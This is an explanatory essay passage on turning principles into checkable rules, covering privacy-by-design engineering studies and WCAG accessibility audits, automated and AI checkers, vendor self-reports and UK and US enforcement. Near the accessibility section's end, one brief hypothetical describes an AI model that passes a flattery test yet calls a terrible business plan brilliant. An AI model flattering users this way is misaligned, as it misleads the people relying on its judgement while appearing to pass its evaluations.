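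Veale and colleagues also doubt that Apple's design protected people very well. Siri sent Apple details such as the names of users' contacts and their relationship to the user, and Apple stored these with the identifier. Even an amateur could often have worked out who the user was from this information. The recordings were therefore hard for Apple's own staff to look up, but not very hard for a determined attacker to identify. Veale and colleagues think organisations that already have basic safeguards often have to choose between keeping data confidential and giving people control over it, and that many make this choice without noticing. They do not accuse Apple of making recordings hard to look up in order to avoid requests.

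The GDPR gives engineers little help with such choices. Bygrave (2017), in *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, argued that Article 25 gave this doctrine much stronger legal support than earlier EU law had. But he thought the provision was unclear about methods, was not communicated directly to the people who engineer systems, and gave them too little incentive to act.

### Starting from the data

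Three privacy researchers, Seda Gürses, Carmela Troncoso and Claudia Diaz, had already criticised the principles in 2011 for lacking engineering content, and Diaz presented the argument in a talk that year. According to the abstract in Oxford Internet Institute's *Engineering Privacy by Design* (2011), the principles "remain vague" and leave many questions open when engineers try to apply them. Researchers were still making the same complaint in *Resistance Technologies* (2025).

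Their alternative was to start from data minimisation, which means working out what data a system needs for its purpose and designing it so that the operator gets no more than that. Troncoso (2017), in *Privacy-preserving systems*, worked through the example of electronic road tolls. The obvious design is a box in each car that reports its location to the toll authority, which then calculates the bill. Drivers have to trust the authority with a record of everywhere they go. Her method leads to a different system:

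1. Define the function exactly. The authority must charge people according to their driving.
2. Separate the parts that the driver controls, such as the box, from those that the authority controls.
3. List each kind of data and its purpose. The system uses location to calculate the bill, the amount to charge the driver, personal details to send the bill, and payment details to collect the money.
4. Move data out of the authority's hands wherever possible. The authority needs the amount but not the location, so the box can calculate the bill and send only the total.
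5. Deal with any new problem this creates. A driver could now tamper with the box to pay less. The box therefore also sends cryptographic commitments, which fix the location and price data without revealing them, and a mathematical proof that the prices follow the official tariff.

The same method gives different results for an online petition and a toll system. The petition's operator needs to know what people support but not who they are, whereas a toll authority has to identify drivers without needing to know where they went. Diaz concluded that engineers have to work out the right kind of minimisation for each system.

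Troncoso later called data minimisation "a bad metaphor", because the toll system still contains all the location data but keeps it in the car. The designers have minimised the risk to drivers and the trust drivers must place in the authority, and those terms describe the goal more accurately.

The method has the engineering content that Cavoukian's principles lack. Two competent engineers who followed it would probably design similar toll systems. However, it gets some of this precision by treating privacy mainly as confidentiality. For a voice assistant, it would tend to lead to a design like Apple's, and it would give the engineer no guidance on how much weight to give a user's wish to see her recordings.

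The method also demands unusual skill. Troncoso acknowledged that cryptographic solutions are expensive and require expertise, while cheaper techniques such as anonymisation are difficult to design and evaluate. A company might condense the method into a checklist for its ordinary engineers, but Diaz warned that people can easily tick off such lists for compliance while leaving some of the risks in place.

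A further difficulty is that software keeps changing. Kostova, Gürses and Troncoso (2020) reviewed privacy engineering research in *Privacy Engineering Meets Software Engineering* and found that it usually assumes one team controls a system with a fixed design. Most companies instead combine services that other teams or suppliers build and update on their own schedules.

Suppose a toll company stores its customer data with a supplier but wants to hide from the supplier how many customers it has. Its engineers disguise the number of queries they send, for example by adding fake ones. Then the supplier moves to a cheaper computing plan and can handle fewer requests. The company must now either process fewer real queries or weaken the disguise by sending fewer fake ones. Neither the company's code nor the published specification of the supplier's service has changed, so a reviewer who looks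 only at the company's own changes would have nothing to review.

Kostova and colleagues therefore object to blaming developers for ignoring privacy research. They argue that developers cannot be expected to have a method for systems like this if researchers have none. This is a fair defence of engineers who try to apply the principles and fail, but interviews suggest that many never try.

### What engineers take privacy to mean

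For *Privacy by designers* (2017), Hadar, Hasson and colleagues interviewed 27 developers who design software in a range of fields. The developers tended to focus on the security side of privacy and play down other parts, such as whether users had agreed to the collection of their data.

Waldman (2018), in *Designing Without Privacy*, found much the same in the United States. Over 16 months in 2016 and 2017, he interviewed nearly 80 engineers, programmers and designers, and based the article on those who had worked for technology companies. He also interviewed 14 lawyers at private firms. Nine of the technologists explicitly equated privacy with encryption, and others used related terms such as "security". One engineer said many of his colleagues believed that "if I encrypt the data, it's private".

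Encryption keeps outsiders from reading data, but it doesn't stop a company from collecting too much data, keeping it too long or using it in ways its customers would dislike. Engineers may settle on security because it gives them definite tasks. An engineer can try to break into a database and see whether she succeeds, but she has no equally obvious way to test whether she has put the individual's interests first.

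Others equated privacy with giving users notice, and some had no working definition. An engineer at a fitness technology company asked Waldman, "What does the word 'privacy' mean? I don't know."

Fifteen of the designers told Waldman that they found it hard to consider users' needs in practice. Four thought it made little sense to design for "the user", because no single user exists. They relied instead on their managers' message or on their own preferences, and one said he would "design for the only person I know: myself". Interpreting a principle about users this way will work badly whenever the users differ from the engineer. Someone hiding from a violent former partner, for instance, may need much stricter location settings than a programmer would think to choose.

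Even engineers who understand the principle may not think they are responsible for it. Bednar, Spiekermann and Langheinrich (2019) interviewed six senior engineers for *Engineering Privacy by Design*. The engineers felt little responsibility for privacy and little control or autonomy in dealing with it. One of Waldman's interviewees, a senior product manager, said that his company cared a great deal about customers' trust, "but that wasn't my job". His job was to build a platform that worked well and that nobody could hack.

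The lawyers often waited for the engineers to come to them. Many of those Waldman interviewed were good at spotting privacy problems in new technology, including subtle ones in retailers' plans to link loyalty schemes to face recognition, but they described their role in advising clients as passive. "Unless someone raises the issue to me, there's nothing I can do," one said. The engineers seldom consulted privacy staff, so a company can employ competent lawyers and engineers and still have nobody who turns the principle into a requirement.

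These studies are small, and none checked what the interviewees had built. An engineer who defines privacy badly in an interview might still design a good product because the rules she works under require it. Waldman does not claim that his sample is representative, and both he and Hadar and colleagues finished their interviews before the GDPR took effect, so attitudes may have improved since. Still, separate groups of researchers found the same confusion of privacy with security, which is what we would expect if engineers had to interpret a vague principle themselves and chose the part they already knew how to build.

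### What helps

Reminding engineers of their principles does not seem to change their decisions much. In a 2018 experiment by McNamara and colleagues, reading the code of ethics of the ACM, a professional association for computing, did not detectably change decisions about software. The experiment may have missed a small effect, and reading a code is a weaker intervention than working for a manager who enforces it. But a company that plans only to circulate its principles should not expect its engineers to behave very differently.

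Concrete rules look more promising, and some engineers say they want them. Many of Waldman's interviewees knew of no checklist or assessment for including privacy in their work. A former engineer at a large sharing-economy company said one "would have been great" and could have prevented some problems. Li and colleagues found in 2020 that developers may be more likely to discuss privacy when an app store, platform or regulator changes its policies than when they consider their own products' features. An app store's policy is usually more definite than a principle, and the store can reject an app that breaks it, so we cannot tell how much of the effect comes from clarity and how much from the threat of rejection.

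Engineers can prevent some failures without interpreting a principle. The first release of the game Pokémon Go gained full access to the Google accounts of players who used them to sign in, including their email and stored documents. Its developers said they had requested these broad permissions by mistake. If so, an automated test that compared the app's permissions with a short approved list would have caught the error without the developers needing to understand privacy better. The test could have reported the error while the engineer was still working on the change, which is when Facebook's developers fixed most of what Infer found.

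However, a rule has to be concrete enough that a project can fail it. In late 2016, Transport for London (TfL) recorded signals from phones at 54 Underground stations for four weeks to study passenger movements. It replaced each phone's hardware address with a scrambled code, and added a secret string of characters, called a salt, to make the scrambling harder to reverse. While the salt stays the same, each phone's code does too, so anyone with the data can follow the phone from day to day. Guidance from the ICO recommended changing the salt after "a short period of time". TfL cited this guidance, consulted the ICO and conducted a DPIA. But according to Veale and colleagues, it appears to have used a single salt, which somebody created by typing random letters without looking at the keyboard.

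Changing the salt daily would have prevented TfL from studying how the same phones moved over several days, so an organisation in its position has a good reason to interpret "short" loosely. European regulators had separately recommended keeping a device's unique identifier for no more than 24 hours. If the ICO had put that limit in its guidance, TfL could not easily have cited the guidance in support of its design, though somebody would still have had to enforce the limit.

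Less evidence supports the use of examples, apart from the EDPS's finding that the best DPIAs came from checklists that included them. The toll and petition cases show engineers how to reason about a design, but an engineer who copied either solution into a different product could easily hide the wrong thing. Ready-made defaults may be more useful, because engineers often keep them. Mhaidli and colleagues found in 2019 that developers tend to keep the default privacy settings of the advertising networks they use. A company could use this habit by giving its engineers components whose defaults already follow the principle. Keeping the defaults does harm when an outside supplier has chosen ones that suit its own business.

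Having a named person to ask can help engineers with cases that the rules do not cover. Tahaei and colleagues used 12 interviews to study privacy champions, who argue for privacy within their software teams. According to the summary in *Evaluating Privacy Perceptions, Experience, and Behavior of Software Development Teams* (2024), they identified a poor privacy culture, conflicts with business priorities and a lack of standard tools as obstacles. Champions try to overcome these through informal discussions, better communication between the people involved, and written documentation.

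We cannot estimate from twelve interviews how often champions alter a product. A team that attracts or tolerates a champion may also have cared more about privacy from the start. Champions may leave, as Kelly left Homeland Security. Appointing a contact is probably not enough. A former programmer at a New York start-up told Waldman that his team was supposed to have a contact for privacy and security, "but I never heard from him".

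The same programmer said he had a thousand things to do, and that privacy "wasn't essential to our success, so it didn't get done". More time would presumably help engineers like him, but they would still need a reason to spend it on privacy instead of the next feature. Waldman found that companies that had faced strong regulatory action were more successful at building privacy into design. This supports Bamberger and Mulligan's emphasis on outside pressure and suggests that engineers' priorities depend heavily on what their managers fear.

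A company that can adopt only one of these measures should probably start with a few concrete rules and a check for each. Where a principle supports incompatible designs, as with the voice assistants, somebody with authority also has to choose between them and record the reason. Veale and colleagues recommend using DPIAs to make such trade-offs explicit. If nobody makes the choice, the engineer who writes the code will make it by default, and a coding agent told to "respect users' privacy" would have to make the same choice.

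## Does passing an accessibility audit mean disabled people can use the product?

Web developers have less interpreting to do than the engineers Waldman interviewed, because W3C has already turned the principle of accessibility into criteria that a page can fail. Passing an audit against those criteria probably makes a site easier for disabled people to use, but doesn't guarantee that they can use it. Blind users run into many problems that the criteria don't cover, and experienced auditors often disagree about whether a page meets a given criterion.

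### From a principle to a pass or fail

Besides the principles, guidelines and success criteria described earlier, W3C's *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.2* (2021) has a fourth layer of techniques, which are known ways to meet the criteria. Developers may meet the criteria in other ways, because only the criteria determine whether a page conforms.

Take a photograph on a news site. A screen reader, which is software that reads a page aloud to a blind person, normally relies on text that the developer has attached to the image. The four layers lead to that text as follows:

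1. The principle is that content should be perceivable.
2. Guideline 1.1 tells developers to provide text alternatives for anything that is not text.
3. Success criterion 1.1.1 requires each text alternative to serve "the equivalent purpose". Pure decoration is an exception, and screen readers must be able to skip it.
4. One sufficient technique is to write a short description in the image's alt attribute, a field in the page's code that sighted visitors do not normally see.

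W3C's *Understanding SC 1.1.1 Non-text Content (Level A)* also lists common failures, such as omitting the attribute or filling it with a file name. A page with a photograph of two world leaders shaking hands fails if the image has no description or is described as "IMG_2041.jpg", and passes if the description names the leaders and says they are shaking hands. But for the same photograph on a website about diplomacy, W3C's example of a good description also covers the leaders' expressions and the other people in the room. The auditor has to decide what the image is for, and two competent auditors may decide differently.

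W3C has also made compromises to get companies to adopt the standard. Every type of CAPTCHA, the puzzle visitors solve to prove they are human, is impossible for people with certain disabilities. W3C's working group believed websites would abandon WCAG before CAPTCHAs, so it allowed CAPTCHAs as long as a site offers versions that use different senses. A site can therefore pass even though some disabled people cannot get in, as W3C acknowledges.

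### What 32 blind users ran into

*Guidelines are Only Half of the Story* (Power, Freire and colleagues, 2012) compared the WCAG 2.0 criteria with the problems blind people have on websites. The researchers asked 32 blind screen reader users to do ordinary tasks, such as booking concert tickets or finding information about council tax. Each of the 16 websites had ten testers, who described aloud what they were doing and rated the severity of each problem. They encountered 1,383 problems. For each one, the researchers looked for a criterion that clearly addressed it and checked whether the page where it occurred met that criterion.

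No accessibility criterion covered 49.6% of the problems users had. For another 42%, a criterion covered the problem and the page failed it. For the remaining 8.4%, the page met the criterion but the user still had the problem.

Many of the problems that the guidelines did not cover involved finding information. Users either did not find it on the page where they expected it, or eventually found it somewhere they did not expect. These two categories made up 13.5% of all problems. On a museum site, for example, users followed a link to an object, but the page did not list the object's room. This would annoy sighted visitors too, so some specialists would call it a usability problem and leave it out of an accessibility standard. Power and colleagues disagree, partly because earlier research found that blind people rate such shared problems as more severe than sighted people do. That makes sense,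 since listening to the wrong page usually takes much longer than glancing at it.

Unclear links were the most common problem that remained on pages that met the relevant criterion. Users complained 117 times that they could not tell where a link led, and in 41 of those cases the page met the criterion on link purpose. In another 16 cases, a site provided a text description of a video, which is enough for Level A, but users wanted an audio description that played along with the video.

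The home page of one site, lflegal.com, met every criterion at all three levels. Its ten users still encountered 51 problems and rated 18 of them major or catastrophic.

Power and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the number of problems between sites that conformed to WCAG 2.0 and sites that did not, and concluded that conformance does not necessarily mean fewer problems. That conclusion seems too pessimistic. The seven sites they treated as conforming, including three that narrowly missed Level A, averaged 59 problems each, while the other nine averaged 108. A comparison of 16 sites can easily miss a real effect, and sites that violated more criteria tended to cause more problems (a correlation of 0.54, leaving out one extreme site).

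Power and colleagues cite two other studies that also found large gaps, both in the first version of WCAG. One, with seven users and two websites, found that the guidelines covered only 27% of problems. The other, a much larger investigation by Britain's Disability Rights Commission, found that they covered 55%.

W3C has since added 17 criteria to the standard in version 2.1 and nine in version 2.2, for a total of 86, according to Disability World's *WCAG 2.2 success criteria*. One of the new criteria covers controls that users have to drag, which can be difficult for people with limited use of their hands. But still no criterion requires a page to contain the information that people expect to find there, so much of the gap between passing an audit and being usable probably remains.

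### Do conforming sites work better?

Counting problems on existing websites cannot show the effect of WCAG conformance itself, because a company that follows WCAG may also hire better designers. Two experiments avoided this by randomly assigning people to more and less accessible sites, but got different results.

*Implementing Recommendations From Web Accessibility Guidelines* (Schmutz, Sonderegger and Sauer, 2017) reports a test of 55 people with visual impairments and 55 without. Each person used one of three sites, which had very low, low or high conformance to WCAG 2.0. Higher conformance improved both groups' performance, measured by how many tasks people completed and how long they took. People also rated the more accessible site more highly.

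Vollenwyder, Petralito and colleagues (2023), in *How compliance with web accessibility standards shapes the experiences of users*, ran a similar experiment with an online shop. They built a low-conformance version and a Level AA version, which differed on 21 criteria, and tested both with 66 people with visual impairments and 65 without. This time conformance had no statistically significant effect on performance or ratings in either group, although people with visual impairments made more positive comments about the Level AA version.

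In his doctoral thesis, Vollenwyder suggests that participants in this unsupervised online study were probably skilled users who knew how to get around barriers. Most online shops also work in similar ways, so people could rely on habit. If he is right, conformance matters more for less experienced users and on less familiar sites, such as a form for claiming a benefit. Neither experiment examined people with hearing, motor or cognitive disabilities, and the gaps may well be larger for them.

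### How often auditors agree

An audit's result also depends on the auditor. WCAG 2.0 counted a criterion as reliably testable by people if at least 80% of knowledgeable evaluators would agree on the conclusion. *Is Accessibility Conformance an Elusive Property?* (Brajnik, Yesilada and Harper, 2012) tested whether evaluators agree this often, using 25 experienced evaluators and 27 students with 14 hours of accessibility coursework. Each independently checked four web pages against all 61 WCAG 2.0 criteria.

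The experienced evaluators almost never reached 80% agreement. On average, 70–75% of them agreed, and their error rate was about 29%. When a page can only pass or fail, agreement can't fall below 50%, so 70% is less agreement than it sounds. The students agreed with one another about as often as the experienced evaluators did but were wrong more often, so agreement between auditors is weak evidence that they are right.

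In an earlier study by the same researchers, as summarised by Power and colleagues, experts missed 32% of the true problems, and 20% of the problems they reported were false. If those rates are typical, an expert audit of a site with 100 real problems could miss 32 of them and report about 17 false ones.

Hiring a second auditor helps, but Brajnik and colleagues (2012) found that the combined reports of two experienced evaluators working independently caught at most 76% of the true problems. In *Group versus Individual Web Accessibility Evaluations*, Brajnik, Vigo and colleagues (2016) tested whether discussion helps. Twenty novices each reviewed a page alone, then met in pairs to agree on a joint report. Discussion raised the share of true problems they identified by eight percentage points, but the pairs still missed 35%. In the 2012 study, combining two novices' separate reports missed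 only 22%.

These figures come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough. But one plausible reason for the difference is that groups can dismiss real problems during discussion. In one study of usability reviews, groups discarded a quarter of the issues their members had found individually. A company that pays for two auditors should probably collect a list from each before they discuss their findings.

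Brajnik and colleagues did not consider their results "the deal breaker" for WCAG, because evaluators still agreed about 70% of the time. That level of agreement is reasonable for a list of things to fix, but more worrying if a contract or lawsuit depends on whether one auditor passed the site.

### What automated checkers find

Automated checkers give consistent results, but they cover a narrower range of problems. A program can easily find an image with no alt attribute. Judging whether a description serves the image's purpose is much harder. *AccessGuru* (2025) notes that rule-based tools can detect violations of syntax and layout but miss violations that depend on meaning.

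Published figures for how much these tools catch vary widely, partly because people count different things. In *Benchmarking Web Accessibility Evaluation Tools*, three experts found 650 violations of 26 criteria on nine web pages. Four of those criteria (page structure, contrast, text alternatives and text resizing) accounted for 408 of the violations. A tool that caught every violation of those four and nothing else could correctly be described as finding 63% of the violations or as covering 15% of the violated criteria. In other cases, counting criteria overstates what a tool catches, because a tool that detects missing image descriptions can be listed as covering criterion 1.1.1 even if it misses every useless description on the page.

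Tools that use AI can now handle some questions of meaning and operate a page. In *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing*, Mishra, Karthik and colleagues (2026) assigned each criterion to a separate AI agent that could press keys, take screenshots and measure contrast. They compared the agents' results with published expert audits of 11 scholarly platforms, using 250 pairs of a page and a criterion, 78 of which the experts had reported as failures. They also tested axe-core, a widely used rule-based checker, and AI models that were given a screenshot and a description of the page's structure but could not interact with the page.

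| Method | Reported failures found | Image description failures found | Keyboard failures found | Share of its alarms that matched an expert report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| axe-core | 36% | 1 of 8 | 0 of 10 | 90% |
| AI model checking many criteria at once | 67% | 4 of 8 | 0 of 10 | 61% |
| AI model checking one criterion at a time | 59% | 7 of 8 | 0 of 10 | 62% |
| AI agents operating the page | 86% | 6 of 8 | 9 of 10 | 56% |

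The agents did best on problems that show up only when someone uses the page. For example, a keyboard user may enter a menu and be unable to leave it, which a screenshot won't show. For image descriptions, a model that only looked at the page did slightly better than the agents, but with eight cases the difference means little.

The agents also raised 53 alarms that matched nothing in the expert reports. Mishra and colleagues reviewed the records and flagged 27 of these as possibly real problems. If all 27 were real, 78% of the agents' alarms would be correct. Some probably are, since experts miss many problems, but nobody has checked them independently.

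Two runs of the agents on the same model gave the same verdict 96% of the time. This is far more consistent than human auditors, but a model can repeat the same mistake, and the novices in Brajnik's experiment showed that consistent reviewers can be wrong.

AI checkers are still limited by the criteria they check against. Mishra and colleagues point out that detecting more violations does not measure whether people can complete their tasks. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (Aljedaani and Mollik, 2026) reviewed 33 studies of language models in this field and found that the evaluations often did not directly involve disabled people. Even if a perfect checker helped a company fix every violation on its site, much of what Power's participants complained about could remain.

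### Vendors' reports on their own products

Buyers often have neither an audit nor a checker's results, so they rely on what the vendor tells them. Vendors usually fill in a form called a Voluntary Product Accessibility Template (VPAT), which lists whether their product meets each criterion.

*Assessing the Accuracy of Vendor-Supplied Accessibility Documentation* (DeLancey, 2015) compared 17 VPATs for library databases and similar products with automated scans. The forms used the 16 web checkpoints then in Section 508. The study found discrepancies in 16 of the 17 forms. Of the 189 answers that the scans could test, 37 (19.6%) were wrong. Nine vendors claimed full compliance on image descriptions, but the scans found problems with image descriptions on 14 of the 17 platforms.

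The true error rate was probably higher, because DeLancey scanned only three pages of each product and did not manually check the 83 answers the software could not assess. She also had trouble getting the forms. Only one vendor had published its VPAT, and another had still not sent one after ten months.

Some errors looked more like confusion than dishonesty. One vendor claimed to let users skip repeated navigation links because its "pages can be bookmarked", which is a different feature.

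Zavala and Reidsma (2020), in *Trust, But Verify*, developed a quicker check. They ran a free browser extension on a typical page from each of seven vendors, then tried to navigate it using only the Tab key. This took three to five minutes per page. All seven vendors had problems that their VPATs did not mention. Taylor & Francis, the only one that claimed to meet every guideline, had the most. Its page trapped keyboard users among the social media buttons at the bottom, and its search bar gave no visible sign when they reached it.

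Zavala and Reidsma therefore treat a perfect VPAT as a warning sign and are more inclined to trust a vendor that admits to specific problems. But vendors don't always fix the problems they admit to. Oxford University Press listed serious problems with image descriptions and keyboard use in 2017, and they were still there more than two years later.

### What the criteria make possible

These vendors' claims were often wrong, but two librarians, Zavala and Reidsma, could show this in an afternoon. If a vendor had promised only to "care about accessibility", they would have had nothing to check. Nobody outside Facebook could have tested PwC's favourable opinion of the company's privacy programme so easily.

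Specific criteria also give people something to enforce. Zavala and Reidsma planned to raise the failures when their library renegotiated its licences. A legislator can write Level AA into a law, and a blind customer can tell a company which criterion its checkout page fails instead of arguing about whether the page is accessible enough. An engineer who reads that a button has no label also knows roughly what to do.

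WCAG is still worth following despite its gaps, which are a reason to extend or supplement it. In Power's study, 42% of the problems occurred on pages that failed a relevant criterion. Meeting those criteria might not have solved all of those problems, but companies had a lot to gain from following the existing standard.

### When the measure replaces the goal

The criteria are a measure of whether disabled people can use a site. Once a contract or law depends on that measure, a company has a reason to improve its score in the cheapest way, which may do little for users. Economists call this Goodhart's law. Zavala and Reidsma found that many images on the publisher Wiley's platform had the description "image". This satisfies a program that looks only for missing descriptions, but a blind reader learns nothing from it and has to listen to the word each time.

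Even when nobody is cheating, a better audit score may not show whether disabled people can use the product. *LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair* (2026) reports that *AccessGuru*, which used a language model to repair web pages, reduced their violation scores by up to 84%. An automated checker calculated those scores, so the result is useful evidence that AI can repair what such a checker detects, but it does not show how much easier the pages became to use.

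The best protection is to keep checking whether products that pass the audit work for disabled people. W3C's *WCAG Evaluation Methodology (WCAG-EM) 2.0* notes that disabled people may help identify barriers that expert evaluation does not easily discover. Vollenwyder's thesis describes how Swiss Federal Railways developed a travel app with visually impaired passengers. An early version, which might well have passed a conformance audit, had a list of short updates that users could open for more detail. Screen reader users found this impractical because the list kept changing and they needed an extra click to reach the details, so the team moved the most important information to fixed places on the screen.

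Behavioural tests for AI need the same check against real use. An assistant that never abandons a correct answer when a user objects would get a perfect score on the flattery test described earlier, but it might still tell someone that a terrible business plan is brilliant. Its developer would discover this only by looking at how the assistant responds in real conversations, and should then add a test for it.

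## What gets audit findings fixed?

Developers leave many easily detected accessibility problems in place for years. The best evidence on what gets problems fixed comes from the UK government, which audits public-sector websites, gives their owners a deadline and then checks again. Owners fixed more than half of the reported problems, and the auditors' persistence after the deadline seems to have mattered at least as much as the deadline.

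### A million home pages

Every year WebAIM runs an automated checker on the home pages of a million popular websites. In 2026 it detected WCAG failures on 95.9% of them, up from 94.8% in 2025 (Ott, *This, Still Not for Everyone*, 2026). The figure was 97.8% when the survey began in 2019. *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (WebAIM, 2026) reports that the average number of errors per page rose from 51 to 56.1 in the past year.

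Six types of error made up 96% of the total: low-contrast text, images without descriptions, form fields without labels, empty links, empty buttons, and pages that do not specify their language. The same six have topped the list for years. A developer can find them in seconds with a free tool, and many take only minutes to fix. Detection is therefore not the main obstacle to fixing these errors, though it may well be for subtler ones that even expert auditors miss.

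The survey does not measure how well audits work, because most of these sites have probably never had one and WebAIM does not ask their owners to fix anything. WebAIM (2025) also found that pages with few errors had been getting better while pages with many had been getting worse, which the average does not show. The number of elements on home pages had also grown by 61% in six years, so a team can fix old errors and add new ones just as fast.

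Home pages with .gov addresses, which US public bodies use, averaged only 19.6 errors in 2025. Accessibility law may be part of the reason, but government sites also carry little advertising, and WebAIM found that pages with advertising networks usually had more errors than average.

### Audit, notify, retest

UK regulations from 2018 require most public bodies to make their websites and apps accessible. The Government Digital Service (GDS) checks whether they do, usually with a short audit that combines an automated checker with manual tests, such as moving through a page by keyboard. It sends the owner a report, normally allows 12 weeks for fixes, and retests the problems it reported. It then passes the case to an equality regulator and recommends either no further action or possible enforcement.

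The Government Digital Service's *Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps* (2024) covers 1,203 websites and 21 apps that GDS tested between January 2022 and September 2024. Only ten of the 1,151 websites that got a short audit had no problems. Across all the tests, owners fixed 16,482 of the 29,787 problems (55.3%).

That figure probably slightly understates the share of problems fixed, because the total includes problems on pages that owners removed and seems to include problems on sites whose 12 weeks were not yet up. Owners fixed 79% of the problems that GDS retested in its short audits, but this overstates the share because it leaves out organisations that never replied.

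GDS had no comparison group, so we don't know how many of these problems the owners would have fixed anyway, for instance during a redesign. Still, most organisations probably would not have fixed half their accessibility problems within a few months without the monitoring, given how little the wider web has improved in seven years. In a GDS survey, 83% of the 276 organisations that responded said the monitoring had helped them fix problems, although organisations that ignored GDS's reports probably ignored its survey too.

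Owners were less willing to make expensive fixes. They fixed 84% of the problems in apps, but tended to leave those involving keyboard use and screen rotation, which can require developers to rebuild parts of the app. The law lets a public body leave a problem unfixed if fixing it would be a disproportionate burden, and owners claimed this for 57% of the apps, compared with 17% of the websites that got short audits. Some made the claim without first doing the cost assessment that the law requires. This is some evidence for the sceptics' prediction that organisations would mostly make cheap corrections, although a conscientious manager with a small budget might also start with those.

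### Deadlines and follow-up

When GDS retested after 12 weeks, 303 of the websites that got short audits had fixed their problems or had a short-term plan to do so. GDS kept writing to the others, and the number eventually reached 640, or 70% of completed cases, so more than half of the successes came after the original deadline. Some owners may only have needed more time, but GDS believes its extra correspondence contributed to the improvement on the previous round's 59%. That earlier round focused on larger organisations, according to the Central Digital and Data Office's *Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps 2020-2021*, which found that smaller ones generally lacked the capacity to make fixes easily. The later result therefore looks slightly better.

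However, planning a fix doesn't guarantee that it will happen. Public bodies must publish a statement listing the known accessibility problems on their sites, and GDS often found that the dates given for fixes had already passed.

US federal agencies have a similar duty under Section 508 but much weaker follow-up. Congress ordered an annual assessment in 2022, after the Justice Department had gone more than a decade without issuing its required report, according to Government Executive (2025). The General Services Administration (GSA) now collects agencies' reports on their own compliance. In GSA's *FY 2025 Section 508 Assessment Report*, agencies reported that only 37% of their most-viewed public web pages fully conformed, and 43 agencies did not respond.

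About 70% of the 60 agencies that responded set no deadlines for fixing accessibility problems. Of those that set deadlines, 80% to 90% said they generally met them. GSA concludes that the main constraint is governance rather than technical difficulty. That is plausible, but agencies that set deadlines probably already have the staff to meet them, and the agencies reported their own results.

A deadline also has to be credible. In April 2024, the Justice Department issued a rule under Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act that required state and local governments to meet WCAG 2.1 at Level AA. Those serving at least 50,000 people had until 24 April 2026. Four days before that date, the department's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) moved their deadline to 26 April 2027 and gave smaller governments until 26 April 2028. College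 associations had asked for a delay, and a government office that represents small organisations said the department had underestimated the costs.

The department may also loosen the rule. In June 2026, the National Association of Counties reported in *DOJ rule grants extension on ADA web-based accessibility requirements* (2026) that the department planned to explore ways to make compliance cheaper. The new dates still stood in November, when Sims (2026) warned governments in *Extended ADA Title II deadline demands a focus on procurement* that the timeline was tight. No government has yet had to comply with the rule, so it has no enforcement record. A city that spent money to meet the original date now has a more accessible website, but its neighbours have learned that waiting can save money.

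### Keeping problems fixed

Even when an organisation fixes everything on an auditor's list, its site can get worse again. GDS compared two rounds of short audits of 47 websites, with the first round in 2020 or 2021. The average number of problems per page fell from 3.3 to 2.0. But the number of sites with an acceptable result at the end of the process was 23 both times, because six sites improved enough to pass and six that had passed before no longer did. Changes in GDS's methods and redesigns of the sites make this comparison rough.

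GDS noticed that teams can lose their knowledge of accessibility when members leave or change jobs. This suggests that somebody should have lasting responsibility for it, but the evidence that a named owner helps is weak. GSA reports that Section 508 managers spent an average of 15 hours a week on the job at agencies with very low conformance, 21 at those in the middle and 18 at those with very high conformance. GSA calls this a slight positive relationship.

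More than half of the agencies had only a part-time manager, who averaged about nine hours a week on the job. Hours may be the wrong measure, though, because a manager who can't stop a release could work full time and change very little. Bamberger and Mulligan would want to know whether the manager has that power.

Acting on findings seems to matter more than writing requirements into contracts. Nearly half of the agencies (48%) said they almost always include accessibility requirements when they ask vendors for bids, but only 30% almost always check what the vendor delivers. GSA found a moderate correlation between the strength of an agency's testing and fixing practices and the conformance of its technology, but no meaningful correlation for purchasing practices. Both correlations rest on agencies' own reports, and agencies that test only a small part of their technology can report misleadingly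 high conformance.

### Threats and lawsuits

Some British organisations answered GDS only after it told them it was sending their details to the regulator. The owners of 69 websites never answered. In England and Wales, such cases go to the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which first sends a letter setting out its powers and a deadline for fixes. From the start of 2022, it sent these letters to 93 public bodies, and 66 of them complied without formal enforcement. The other cases were still open when GDS published its report.

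This is the best evidence that adding a threat to a report and a retest gets more problems fixed. The 71% success rate is impressive because the EHRC considers action against organisations that have failed to engage with GDS or to fix most of their problems. The threat was also fairly mild, since the EHRC didn't have to fine anybody. But GDS recommended that regulators consider action in 310 cases, roughly three for every letter the EHRC sent, so a stubborn organisation had a good chance of hearing nothing more.

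GDS could measure the effect of the threat by putting a warning from the regulator in a random half of its first reports. Every organisation would get the same 12 weeks and retest, so a higher fix rate in the warned group would be due to the warning.

It is harder to tell whether lawsuits help. Plaintiffs in the United States file thousands of lawsuits over inaccessible websites every year, many of them against online shops, but a defendant can pay a settlement and do little to its site. Shopping sites averaged 71.2 errors per home page in WebAIM's 2025 survey, more than any other category. This doesn't show whether lawsuits work, because shops have complicated pages and may attract lawsuits because they have so many errors, and the survey includes shops in countries where such lawsuits are rare. Researchers would learn more by comparing companies that were sued with similar ones that weren't,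 and checking both groups' sites before and after the lawsuits.

The European Accessibility Act is also too recent to judge. It has applied since 28 June 2025 and leaves enforcement to national authorities. Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026) points out that WebAIM's figures deteriorated after the Act took effect. But WebAIM ran its scan in February 2026, less than eight months later, and many of the million home pages it tested belong to organisations the Act does not cover. The scan is therefore weak evidence about whether companies covered by the Act have fixed more problems.

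### Buying the appearance of a fix

A company that fears a lawsuit may look for something quicker than repairing its website. Several vendors sell overlays, which are scripts that try to correct accessibility problems in the visitor's browser and often display a menu for changing things like text size and contrast. The site's owner can install one in minutes without changing the faulty code.

Overlays can enlarge text fairly easily but are much worse at fixing problems that depend on meaning, such as what a photograph is for or how a badly built checkout form should work. In January 2025, the FTC announced that accessiBe, one of the best-known overlay vendors, would pay $1 million to settle charges that it had falsely claimed its AI-powered widget could make any website comply with WCAG, and had passed off reviews it was connected to as independent opinions.

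The FTC's case was about what accessiBe told its customers, so a shop that had relied on the overlay still had to find and fix the faults in its own code. A buyer can protect itself by asking an auditor to retest the site with the overlay running, including with a screen reader.

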